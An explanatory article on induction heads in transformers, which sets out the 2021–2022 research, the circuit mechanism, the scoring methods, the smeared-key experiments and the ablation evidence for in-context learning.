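# Induction heads: a mechanism found in small transformers and carried over to larger ones

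## What was found in small models and what was claimed about larger ones

An induction head is a small component inside a transformer, the kind of neural network used in current language models. When a word appears a second time in a text, the head finds the first occurrence, looks at what followed it, and raises the probability that the same word will come next. If a letter has mentioned "Inspector Okafor" once, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Inspector". Researchers write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

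Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, identified induction heads in transformers small enough that the researchers could explain nearly everything the networks computed. A few months later Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that the same heads might be responsible for most of what far larger models gain from the text they are given. The two teams overlapped heavily and worked at Anthropic, an AI company. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, but the models researchers can take apart are much smaller than the ones people use. The work on induction heads is an early and much-studied attempt to extend findings from small models to large ones.

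### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is trained on this task, called next-token prediction, using a large amount of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the tokens that came next in the text become slightly more probable.

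Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one in ten gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Because the scale is logarithmic, a drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5, whatever the starting loss.

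A model's size is its number of parameters. Its progress through training is the number of training tokens it has processed. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training and can compare them to work out when an ability appeared.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention carries information from one position to another (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), while the MLP layer reworks the information at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Each layer has several attention heads running side by side. At every position, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that position and the earlier ones, and it brings over information from wherever the weight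 is high. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token much of the weight. Each head and each MLP layer adds its result to the list, so a head in a later layer can build on what an earlier head added. Induction heads use the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer has no induction heads.

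Researchers learn what a component contributes by removing it and seeing what gets worse, a method called ablation. Olsson and colleagues ran the model without the head they were testing. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead replaced the head's output with its average over many prompts, because setting the output to zero can put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

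### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt, or context, to predict later text better. The model's parameters don't change, so nothing from one prompt carries over to the next.

There are two common ways to measure this, and Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions about induction heads differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure.

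One way is to compare the loss at an early position in a text with the loss at a late position. If the model makes good use of context, the later token should be easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues picked the 50th and the 500th token, "somewhat arbitrarily" by their own account. By token 50 a text has usually given away its language and type, and token 500 lies near the end of a 512-token stretch. They subtracted the early loss from the late loss and called the result the in-context learning score, which makes a bigger improvement a more negative number. Yin and Steinhardt turned the sign round and renamed the quantity token-loss difference:

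token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

with both losses averaged over many texts. A value of 0.4 nats means that the right token is, in the geometric average, about one and a half times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

The other measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases a model gets right when the prompt first shows a few solved examples of the task. Yin and Steinhardt evaluated models on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten solved examples per prompt. Few-shot accuracy is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning, because giving examples in the prompt is how users came to get models to translate or do arithmetic without retraining them.

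It would be convenient if the two measures went together. A made-up example shows how they can come apart. Model P is very good at repetition and at little else. On a pile of long contracts its loss averages 3.2 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, because by then names and clauses have begun to recur and P copies them. Its token-loss difference is 0.6. Now give it this prompt:

*Peru: Lima, Norway: Oslo, Kenya:*

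The answer, Nairobi, is not in the prompt. The colon appears twice earlier, followed once by "Lima" and once by "Oslo". Copying favours those two, so P gets this case wrong, as it does nearly every case of this kind.

Model Q copies poorly, but it infers from the examples that the task is to name capitals, and it answers "Nairobi". Its loss on the contracts is 2.5 nats at token 50 and 2.4 at token 500, a token-loss difference of 0.1. Q therefore does better than P on the capitals and predicts the contracts better at both positions, but its token-loss difference is only a sixth of P's.

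The example also shows that the measure compares a model only with itself, so a model that is already good at token 50 has less left to gain by token 500. The measure is still in use. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies a version that averages the early loss over tokens 40 to 60. The paper distinguishes a lower loss at some position from a larger improvement over the model's own early loss.

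Olsson and colleagues knew about both measures. They chose the loss-based one because it covers everything a model may pick up from context and doesn't depend on anyone's selection of tasks, though they acknowledged that it isolates no particular behaviour. They also assumed that general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks, and much of the later argument is about that assumption. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in 12 models, tracked both quantities, and concluded that the two measure "two very different things".

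Few-shot accuracy also has a weakness, because a model can do well on some few-shot tasks by copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) separates extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt (such as picking the first word of a list), from abstractive ones, where the model has to produce it, as in the Nairobi example. But if an abstractive task has only a handful of possible answers, the right one has probably appeared among the solved examples, and a model can benefit from repeating it. Şahin and colleagues therefore also ran their tests with solved examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the question being tested.

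### The record of 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues published their work on 22 December 2021. They studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, known as attention-only models. These are far simpler than GPT-3, a large model of the time, which has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in the two-layer models and concluded that these heads explain in-context learning there. They were cautious about larger models in the introduction, where they announced a follow-up that would show the idea to be "at least partially relevant". Towards the end they made a stronger claim, writing that large models form many induction heads, which also rely on a previous-token head, and that these seem to be a central driver of in-context learning at all sizes.

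In a follow-up published on 8 March 2022, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers over the course of their training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They hypothesized that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformer models. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and rated it as causal for the small models but mainly correlational for the large ones.

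The hypothesis about large models was also broader. In the two-layer models, induction heads mostly find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues conjectured that large models, with their richer internal representations, also have heads that match by similarity, so that the earlier pair need only resemble the present one in those representations. Such a head could help to translate a sentence by finding the corresponding word in the other language and moving on to the next one.

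### Carrying a mechanism over to larger models

The more familiar way to forecast a larger model's performance is to measure the loss or a test score in models of increasing size, fit a curve and read off the value for the next size up. Scaling laws, the regularities that link loss to parameters, data and computing power, are the best-known example. This method requires no understanding of how the models work and provides none, even when the forecast is correct.

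Carrying a mechanism over to a larger model starts from a circuit, which is a set of components and the flow of information between them, and from evidence that this circuit produces some behaviour in a small model. The inference is that the larger model has counterparts of those components, connected in the same way and doing the same job. If so, certain heads in the larger model will show a certain attention pattern, and ablating them will damage one ability and spare others. The inference also yields predictions for kinds of text on which no one has measured a score. For instance, an induction head should continue a repeating string of random tokens, although no such string occurs in ordinary writing.

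Olsson and colleagues compare the relation between a model's loss and its circuits to that between thermodynamics and the physics of single particles. Temperature and pressure obey simple laws whatever each molecule is doing, and loss can likewise follow a smooth curve whatever the circuits are doing. In 2022 they found roughly the same token-loss difference in tiny models and in the 13-billion-parameter one. One would expect this if the same heads were at work throughout, but different mechanisms could in principle produce the same number. A mechanism can also explain why a trend breaks. One-layer transformers don't follow the scaling laws that fit deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues think it plausible that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads.

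Olsson and colleagues gave no rule for how similar small and large models must be to justify the inference from small to large. They classed this step of their argument as an analogy and called it a matter of judgment.

### Existence, timing and share

The 2022 inference combines three separate claims: that larger models have induction heads, that the heads form in the same short early window of training in models of every size, and that they account for most of the larger models' in-context learning.

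Researchers need only one trained model to test whether induction heads exist. They give it a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, they look for heads that attend to the token that came after the current one the first time, and that raise that token's probability. Because the sequence is random, knowledge of which words usually go together can't produce this pattern. Elhage and colleagues had worked out the mechanism from the parameters, but that is much harder in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by this behaviour instead. Their definition makes the claim easy to check but somewhat weak. A head could pass the test and have quite different internal wiring, so showing that the same *circuit* exists in large models requires more evidence.

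Testing the timing requires closely spaced checkpoints from the start of training, not just the finished model. Olsson and colleagues located what they call the phase change in this early part of training. It is a brief period in which induction heads form, the token-loss difference jumps and the loss curve shows a bump. They measure the period in training tokens, so it may take up a much larger share of a short training run than of a long one.

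The heads' share of in-context learning is the hardest of the three to establish. The heads and the token-loss difference rise together, which is suggestive, but both could result from something else that the network acquires at that moment, such as a general ability to combine the work of heads in different layers. Better evidence comes from ablating the heads in a large model, or changing how it trains, and then measuring how much in-context learning is left.

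The claims about when induction heads form and how much they contribute both depend on the heads existing in large models, but are otherwise independent. A large model might form many induction heads at the expected point in training and still do its few-shot tasks mainly by other means. Or the heads might form late and gradually, but account for most of the model's few-shot performance once formed. Their contribution can also change later in training. Olsson and colleagues thought their argument was stronger for the phase change itself than for the end of training, because a lot may happen in between without changing the token-loss difference.

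The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning also has no definite meaning unless it specifies a measure of in-context learning and a point in training. Ablating the induction heads of the invented model P would remove most of its token-loss difference but would not change its score on capitals, which was already close to zero. In model Q, the same ablation might barely change few-shot accuracy.

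## How an induction head works in a two-layer model

A transformer without MLP layers mostly moves information between token positions and adds it up. Researchers can therefore multiply its weight matrices together and see from the product how one token affects the prediction at a later one. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model this way and traced its induction heads to particular matrices.

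### The residual stream and the two circuits of a head

The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token at that position. In the 2021 models the vector usually had 768 entries, and each of the 12 heads in a layer worked with 64 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a head adds 1 to one token's logit, that token becomes about 2.7 times as probable relative to each of the others.

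An early head's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component subtracts it. Each head writes to only a small part of the available dimensions, so the vector at one position can hold its own token in some directions and, in others, the information about a different token that induction heads depend on.

In the usual description of attention, a head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at another position is an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and a fourth matrix converts the average into the output. Elhage and colleagues regrouped the four matrices into two products:

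attention score of position j for position i = x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j

output at position i = sum over j of A_ij · W_OV · x_j

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, and A_ij is the attention that position i gives to position j. W_QK, the product of the query and key matrices, belongs to the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV, the product of the value and output matrices, belongs to its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. Researchers can study the two circuits separately, for example by recording the attention weights in one run and holding them fixed in the next.

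Each circuit of a first-layer head, combined with the embedding and unembedding, becomes a table over pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. The QK table gives a score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and the OV table gives the effect of each earlier token on each logit. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

### From a match to a copy

An induction head has to attend one position past the match. If the text so far is K T M K, the head has to attend to T, the token after the first K. If it compared the current K with the earlier tokens themselves, it would match the first K and copy it, and the model would predict K after K.

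In the two-layer model, the keys solve this problem, with two heads sharing the work:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 2 now holds T and, in other directions, a record that the token before it was K.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from these records. The score is high wherever the record matches the current token. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which is T.

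Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for a later head building its keys from an earlier head's output. A later head can also build its queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition) from that output. In the model they analyzed, K-composition with the previous-token head makes induction possible.

To put numbers on the example, let a match between the record and the current token score 5, and let everything else score 0. From the last position the head then assigns these weights:

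| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Score for the current K | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | T | K | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | M | T | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | K | M | 0 | 0.007 |

The score of 5 for T contributes e⁵ ≈ 148.4 to the softmax and each of the three zero scores contributes e⁰ = 1, so the weight on T is 148.4 / 151.4 ≈ 0.98.

Suppose the OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of any token that has the head's full attention. The head then adds 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 to T's logit. K gains about 0.05 from its two positions, and M gains about 0.03. If the vocabulary has 50 tokens and all started equally likely, T's probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.51, and the loss on T falls from 3.91 nats to 0.68.

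A score of 5 is enough only because the sequence is so short. Among 512 positions, the same match would receive 148.4 / 659.4, or about 0.23, of the attention, and the score would have to be roughly 10 for it to receive 0.98 again. If K had occurred twice before, followed once by T and once by M, this head would split its attention evenly between them and raise both logits. If K were new, all the scores would be 0 and the head would copy a little from every position. Trained heads avoid this by attending to a special token at the start of the text when nothing matches, which adds almost nothing to the output.

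### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

A one-layer model can't perform induction because it has no earlier head to record, at each position, which token came before. Olsson and colleagues explain that an attention score in such a model depends only on the current token and the token at the position being attended to, while induction requires the score to depend on the token before that position.

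Induction predicts T after K T M K and M after K M T K. At the last position, a one-layer head can attend to the same four tokens in both cases, so if it ignores position, it produces the same output for both. A head that always attends two places back would get both right, but it would fail on K T M M K, where the two Ks are farther apart.

One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues describe them as a collection of rules, each linking an earlier token and the current token to a next token that becomes more probable. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mainly copying. Such a head can make "Okafor" more probable after "Inspector" if "Okafor" has appeared earlier and the training text made that pair plausible. With random tokens, there is no plausible pair to rely on. One layer can imitate induction in the special case where the same word can be split into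 tokens in two ways. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". If the single token appeared earlier, a head can attend to it from "R" and make "alph" more probable, because the vocabulary fixes the two halves.

A large enough single layer could do more, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do the task. The proof is based on how much information two people must exchange if each has half of the input. In one version, the sequence consists of pairs, each a marker followed by a 0 or a 1, and ends with a question mark. Ana has only the digits, and Ben has only the markers, which are all blank except for one question mark that he has put wherever he likes. The task is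 to output the digit that follows Ben's question mark.

In a one-layer transformer, the attention score of a digit depends on that digit, its position and the final token. Ana knows all three, so she can add up her digits' contributions to each head and send Ben the totals. Ben then adds his markers' contributions and works out the model's answer. He could use the same totals to work out the answer for any other placement of his question mark, so they must encode every one of Ana's digits. The number of heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits per number, must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of pairs. A two-layer model avoids this restriction because its first layer can write each marker into the position of the digit after it, so Ana can no longer compute her digits' contributions alone.

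The result also covers models with an MLP after the attention layer, because Ben can compute the MLP himself. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the same limit in terms of sequence length. A single layer can't compute induction if its size grows more slowly than the sequence. The limit doesn't apply to the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues altered so that a key could include the previous token.

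*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) defines the task exactly, using a definition from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky. For position i, the target is the largest j ≤ i for which the token at j − 1 equals the token at i, or 0 if there is none. In K T M K, the target for position 4 is position 2. The definition always picks the most recent match, whereas the head in the worked example gives equal weight to all matches. The paper's own limit applies to a harder version, in which each lookup starts where the last one ended. One layer with k heads and no MLP can't carry out k + 1 of these lookups in a row.

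### Tests on the weights

If the two-step account is right, it should be visible in the matrices before anyone runs the model. After the first layer, the residual stream at position j contains the embedding of the token before it, as transformed by the previous-token head's OV circuit. Putting that into the formula for the attention score gives a term that depends on two tokens only, the current one and the one at j − 1:

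score = t_iᵀ · W · t_(j−1), where W = W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_OV(prev) · W_E

Each t is a vector with a 1 in the entry for its token and 0 everywhere else. W_E is the embedding matrix, W_QK belongs to the induction head, and W_OV(prev) belongs to the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues write this term as Id ⊗ h_prev ⊗ W. The identity, Id, means that the query comes directly from the current position, and h_prev means that the key comes from one position earlier through the previous-token head. W contains the score for every pair of tokens.

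For an induction head, W should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, so its diagonal should be large. In the K T M K example, W has 5 in every diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, and the table for the OV circuit has 4 in every diagonal entry. Real matrices are less regular, so Elhage and colleagues summarise them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits, while a positive eigenvalue of W means that W gives high attention scores when both tokens come from a particular group.

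The summary statistic is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. For example, eigenvalues of 5, 4 and −1 give 8 / 10 = 0.8. Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of their two-layer model with this statistic for W on one axis and for the OV circuit on the other. All the induction heads were in the corner where both values are strongly positive.

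The test is not circular, even though Elhage and colleagues first picked out these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. Strong composition could just as well have occurred with negative eigenvalues, and it implies nothing about the sign of the eigenvalues in the OV circuit.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying, but they don't prove it. For example, in a two-token vocabulary, an OV table with the rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the statistic as a working measure.

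They later corrected their account of the two-layer model as well. A software bug had made their measure of composition respond strongly to the link between induction heads and the previous-token head and filter out most other links. The corrected figure still shows that link, but it also shows two of the induction heads using the output of another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

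### How much of the head the simple account covers

The eigenvalues show that the expected term is present in the weights, but not how much of a head's usefulness comes from it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested this in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their 2022 paper. Redwood had trained its own two-layer attention-only transformers and found the same arrangement, often with one previous-token head and one induction head.

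Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head. If ablation raises the loss by 0.10 nats and the idealised version raises it by only 0.01, the idealised version has recovered 90% of the difference. A previous-token head that attends only to the previous token recovered 99%. An induction head that attends only to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10%. The two rules together therefore leave out about a quarter of what the induction head's attention pattern contributes.

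Redwood researchers later ran a stricter test, described in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads, and measured the loss after tokens for which induction tends to help. To test a hypothesis, they fed a different, randomly chosen text into every path through the model that should be irrelevant under that hypothesis. If those paths don't matter, the loss should stay the same.

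Feeding the induction heads only the wrong text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the simple account has to explain that gap of 0.053. It claims that the values depend only on the embedding of the attended token; that the keys depend only on the token before it, by way of the previous-token head; and that the queries depend only on the current token's embedding. When the researchers imposed each restriction alone, the model recovered 90% of the gap for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. With all three restrictions at once, it recovered 35%.

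Much of what the simple account missed was related to it. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to earlier copies of it. This changes how the residual stream represents that token, and the induction heads use the changed representation in their queries. The induction heads also match on more than one preceding token. When the researchers allowed for both effects, a fairly specific account recovered 86% and a looser one 91%. Some contributors to the 2022 paper had guessed in advance roughly how badly the simple version would do.

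The 65% and the 35% come from different models and measure different things. Scherlis changed only where one head attends, so his test doesn't show whether the head forms its attention pattern as the account describes. The later test restricts the inputs to the queries, keys and values at once. It's fair to conclude that the two-step circuit describes these heads correctly in outline but is a poor replacement for them, even in models this small.

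*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overall structure in four training runs of a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads. Earlier work had identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads in this model. The runs differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. For each head, the study measured how the loss on individual tokens varies with the overall loss when the head's weights change slightly. When tokens were grouped by this measure, the same kinds of token, including repeated pairs, ended up in similar places in all four runs.

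### The two scores

Only a sufficiently simple model has a W to read. For other models, Olsson and colleagues score each head by its behavior on random tokens.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. For a random sequence of n tokens followed by the same sequence again, the token at position i in the second half first occurred at i − n, and the token after that occurrence is at i − n + 1. The score is the average attention on that position:

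prefix-matching score = (1/n) × sum of A_(i, i−n+1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

In the repeated sequence K T M K T M, the head from the worked example gives 0.980 of its attention from position 4 to position 2, 0.974 from position 5 to position 3, and 0.967 from position 6 to position 4. These weights average 0.97 and fall slightly because more positions share the remainder. A head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.21 on the same three pairs, and a perfect previous-token head would average 0.

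Olsson and colleagues used sequences of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest. They repeated each sequence four times and averaged the scores over ten such examples. Chance contributes much less to the score when the sequences are longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores below 0.03 on 25 tokens followed by one repetition.

The copying score measures what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues take the head's output, pass it directly through the unembedding, and subtract the mean from the resulting changes in the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. They set negative values to zero and compare the increase for the attended token with the increase for all tokens in the sample. They put the raw ratio between 0 and 0.5 and stretch it to a scale from −1 to 1. With s as the attended token's share of the total increase,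 a simple version with the same end points is:

copying score = 2s − 1

Suppose a head attends to T, and its output changes the logits of K, T, M and a fourth token by 1.5, 4, 1.5 and −3. The mean change is 1, and subtracting it leaves 0.5, 3, 0.5 and −4. The negative value is then set to 0, so the total is 4 and T's share of it is 3/4. Rescaling that share to run from −1 to 1 gives a score of 0.5.

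An induction head needs to score well on both prefix matching and copying. Many heads copy without matching any prefix, as in one-layer models. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues also found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. These heads have a high prefix-matching score but a negative copying score, so they don't count as induction heads.

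In small attention-only models, where researchers can compute both the scores and the eigenvalues, Olsson and colleagues found that the copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue statistic of the OV circuit, and the prefix-matching score with the sum of the eigenvalues of W. This supports using the scores as a stand-in for the weights, but researchers can only make the comparison in models where they can analyze the weights directly and so need the scores least.

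### From weights to behaviour

In 2021 the term "induction head" had no strict definition. Elhage and colleagues had found that certain behaviours and mechanisms tended to occur together, and they used the term for heads that had them. The follow-up needed a definition that would work in models with MLP layers, where the derivation of W breaks down. The derivation relies on the residual stream being a sum of contributions that each pass through the next matrix independently. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to its whole input, so its response to two contributions together isn't the sum of its responses to each. If an MLP layer sits between the previous-token head and the induction head, part of the record may reach the keys in a form that no product of matrices describes.

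Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition avoids this problem because it can be applied using only a head's attention weights and outputs. The same measurement works on models with two layers or 40, and on every training checkpoint, which makes it possible to compare them. The definition also covers heads that produce the behaviour through a different circuit, such as the one Olsson and colleagues report in GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

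A high score therefore doesn't identify the circuit behind it. The copying score is also less informative in deep models, because it measures only a head's direct contribution to the logits. A second-layer head in a two-layer attention-only model has no other effect on the output, but in a deep model, dozens of later layers can build on the head's output or cancel it without changing the score.

The scores also form a continuum. Olsson and colleagues report a clear group of heads far above chance, but their definition sets no threshold, and the distribution is less sharp in their larger models than in their small ones. The number of induction heads a researcher counts in a large model therefore depends partly on the cutoff they choose.

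## The 2022 evidence from small models up to 13 billion parameters

With scores that work on any transformer, Olsson and colleagues could look for induction heads in models too complicated to take apart. They compare the approach to neuroscience, where researchers who can't read a brain's wiring still learn from watching it develop, studying injuries and interfering with it in animals. They make six arguments:

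1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, early in training.
2. A change to the architecture that makes the heads easier to form also shifts the gain in in-context learning.
3. Ablating the heads in small models removes most of the in-context learning.
4. Some induction heads in the largest model translate or match abstract patterns as well as copy.
5. The mechanism known from small models should help with in-context learning, and it could extend to such patterns.
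6. The measurements look alike in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same.

### The models and their checkpoints

The 34 models belong to four series. The first consists of attention-only transformers with one to six layers, and the second of transformers with the same depths that also have MLP layers. The researchers trained these small models for the study, on about 10 billion tokens each. The third series, called full-scale, ranges from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic also used it in other projects. The fourth consists of models with a modified attention layer, along with ordinary models trained the same way for comparison.

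The small models have 12 heads in every layer. The full-scale ones grow in width as well as depth, so the number of heads rises steeply (the parameter counts leave out the embeddings):

| Layers | Parameters | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
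| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. All models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so a change that appeared in several of them at the same point in training could have been caused by the text. To check this, they trained the small models again on internet books alone, and the phase change developed in the same way.

The small models have 200 checkpoints, one every 50 training steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15, and the number of steps doubles from each checkpoint to the next, apart from one or two at the end. All have one at 2.15 billion tokens, and in the models with up to 16 layers, the next two are at 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion. The two largest models processed more tokens per step from some point after 2.15 billion, so their later checkpoints are even farther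 apart.

### What changes in the phase change

In models of every size with more than one layer, the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats early in training, then rises abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stays there until training ends. In one-layer models, the difference never rises much.

In the same stretch of training, the prefix-matching scores of some heads also rise sharply, except in one-layer models, where no head acquires a high score. The loss curve shows a bump, the only point in training where the fall in loss speeds up instead of slowing down. Olsson and colleagues think such a bump must reflect a widespread change, because the curve averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for instance, would hardly show. After the phase change, predictions also keep improving past about the 50th token of a text, where they largely stopped improving before.

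The researchers also picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each token, which gave them a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists differ most, then plotted each training run as a path along those directions. Only the paths of models with more than one layer turn sharply during the phase change.

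Olsson and colleagues put the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which they estimate is 1 to 2% of the way through a large model's training. For the small models, they give 1 to 3 billion tokens, or 10 to 30% of the run. They don't explain the difference. Later work, including *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads*, studies what determines the timing.

In AXRP (2023), an interview podcast, co-author Neel Nanda said that the formation of induction heads "exactly coincides" with the gain in in-context learning. That is a fair description of the small models, which have about 40 checkpoints within their phase change. The full-scale models have at most one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. This is enough to establish that the heads and the gain appeared within the same few billion tokens, but not which came first or how closely the two curves follow each other.

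To see what the models learn at this point, the researchers compared losses on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the phase change. The losses differed mostly on repeated text. The models became much better at predicting "leys", the last piece of the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This mistake is more informative than the improvement, because almost any better use of context would help with "leys", while a model that has just learned to repeat whatever came after "Mrs" should do worse on "Potter". But the researchers chose the passage for fun and describe the comparison as anecdotal.

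More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change. (A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would be only 63%, so the starting value must often be below 0.1.) Olsson and colleagues call it naive to infer that induction heads account for this share of in-context learning. A general ability to combine layers, for instance, would make many other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how the heads emerge, still calls the match in timing an "interesting coincidence".

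The training schedule is another possible common cause. In the small models, the researchers reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change. But they raised the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change. This increase probably doesn't set the timing, because models with the same schedule went through the phase change at different times when the researchers altered the attention layer.

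### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues also built models in which a head can perform induction without the help of a previous-token head. Each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1), with s = σ(α)

Each head learns its own α during training. The function σ converts α into a number s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the head works as usual, and at s = 0 every key except the first comes from the previous position. The first token's key remains unchanged at any s. The researchers call the resulting keys smeared keys.

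For example, in the sequence P K T M K, a head might give a score of 5 to any key made from K when the current token is also K, and 0 to any other key. If s is 0.5, both Ks and the T between them score 2.5, because half of each key comes from a K. P and M score 0, so T receives only 0.32 of the head's attention. If training lowers s to 0.1, T's score rises to 4.5, each K's drops to 0.5, and T receives 0.94 of the attention. Copying T then completes the induction within one layer.

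If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, smeared keys should let one-layer models go through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and might make it happen earlier in deeper models. If induction heads are one of several major mechanisms, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. The researchers found that the one-layer model with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, and that the two-layer one did so earlier than its ordinary counterpart. They also mention an earlier gain in larger models but show results only for one and two layers.

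This is good evidence against the idea that a general ability to combine layers causes the whole gain, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine and still shows the jump once its keys can include the previous token. But smearing lets a head use the previous token for any purpose, not just induction, so some of the gain could come from other uses.

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, meaning that a model with these heads and little else can make the gain. Large models have many other components, and the experiment doesn't rule out other mechanisms in them, or a change of mechanism later in training. The researchers grade this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

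### Removing heads from the small models

The researchers consider ablation by far their strongest evidence for the models they tested this way. They ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, removing one head at a time. They first ran the model normally and recorded every head's attention weights, then ran it again with those weights fixed and one head's output set to zero.

The test fixes the attention weights, so it measures what a head contributes to the content passed on but not its influence on where later heads attend. The reported effects are therefore about the second half of the circuit. A previous-token head could look unimportant in this test even if the induction heads can't find their match without it.

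In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the beginning of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general patterns in language or from context, so when ablation damages the first method, context can contribute more. In a hypothetical example, if an ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 nats at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.7 at token 500, the model is worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

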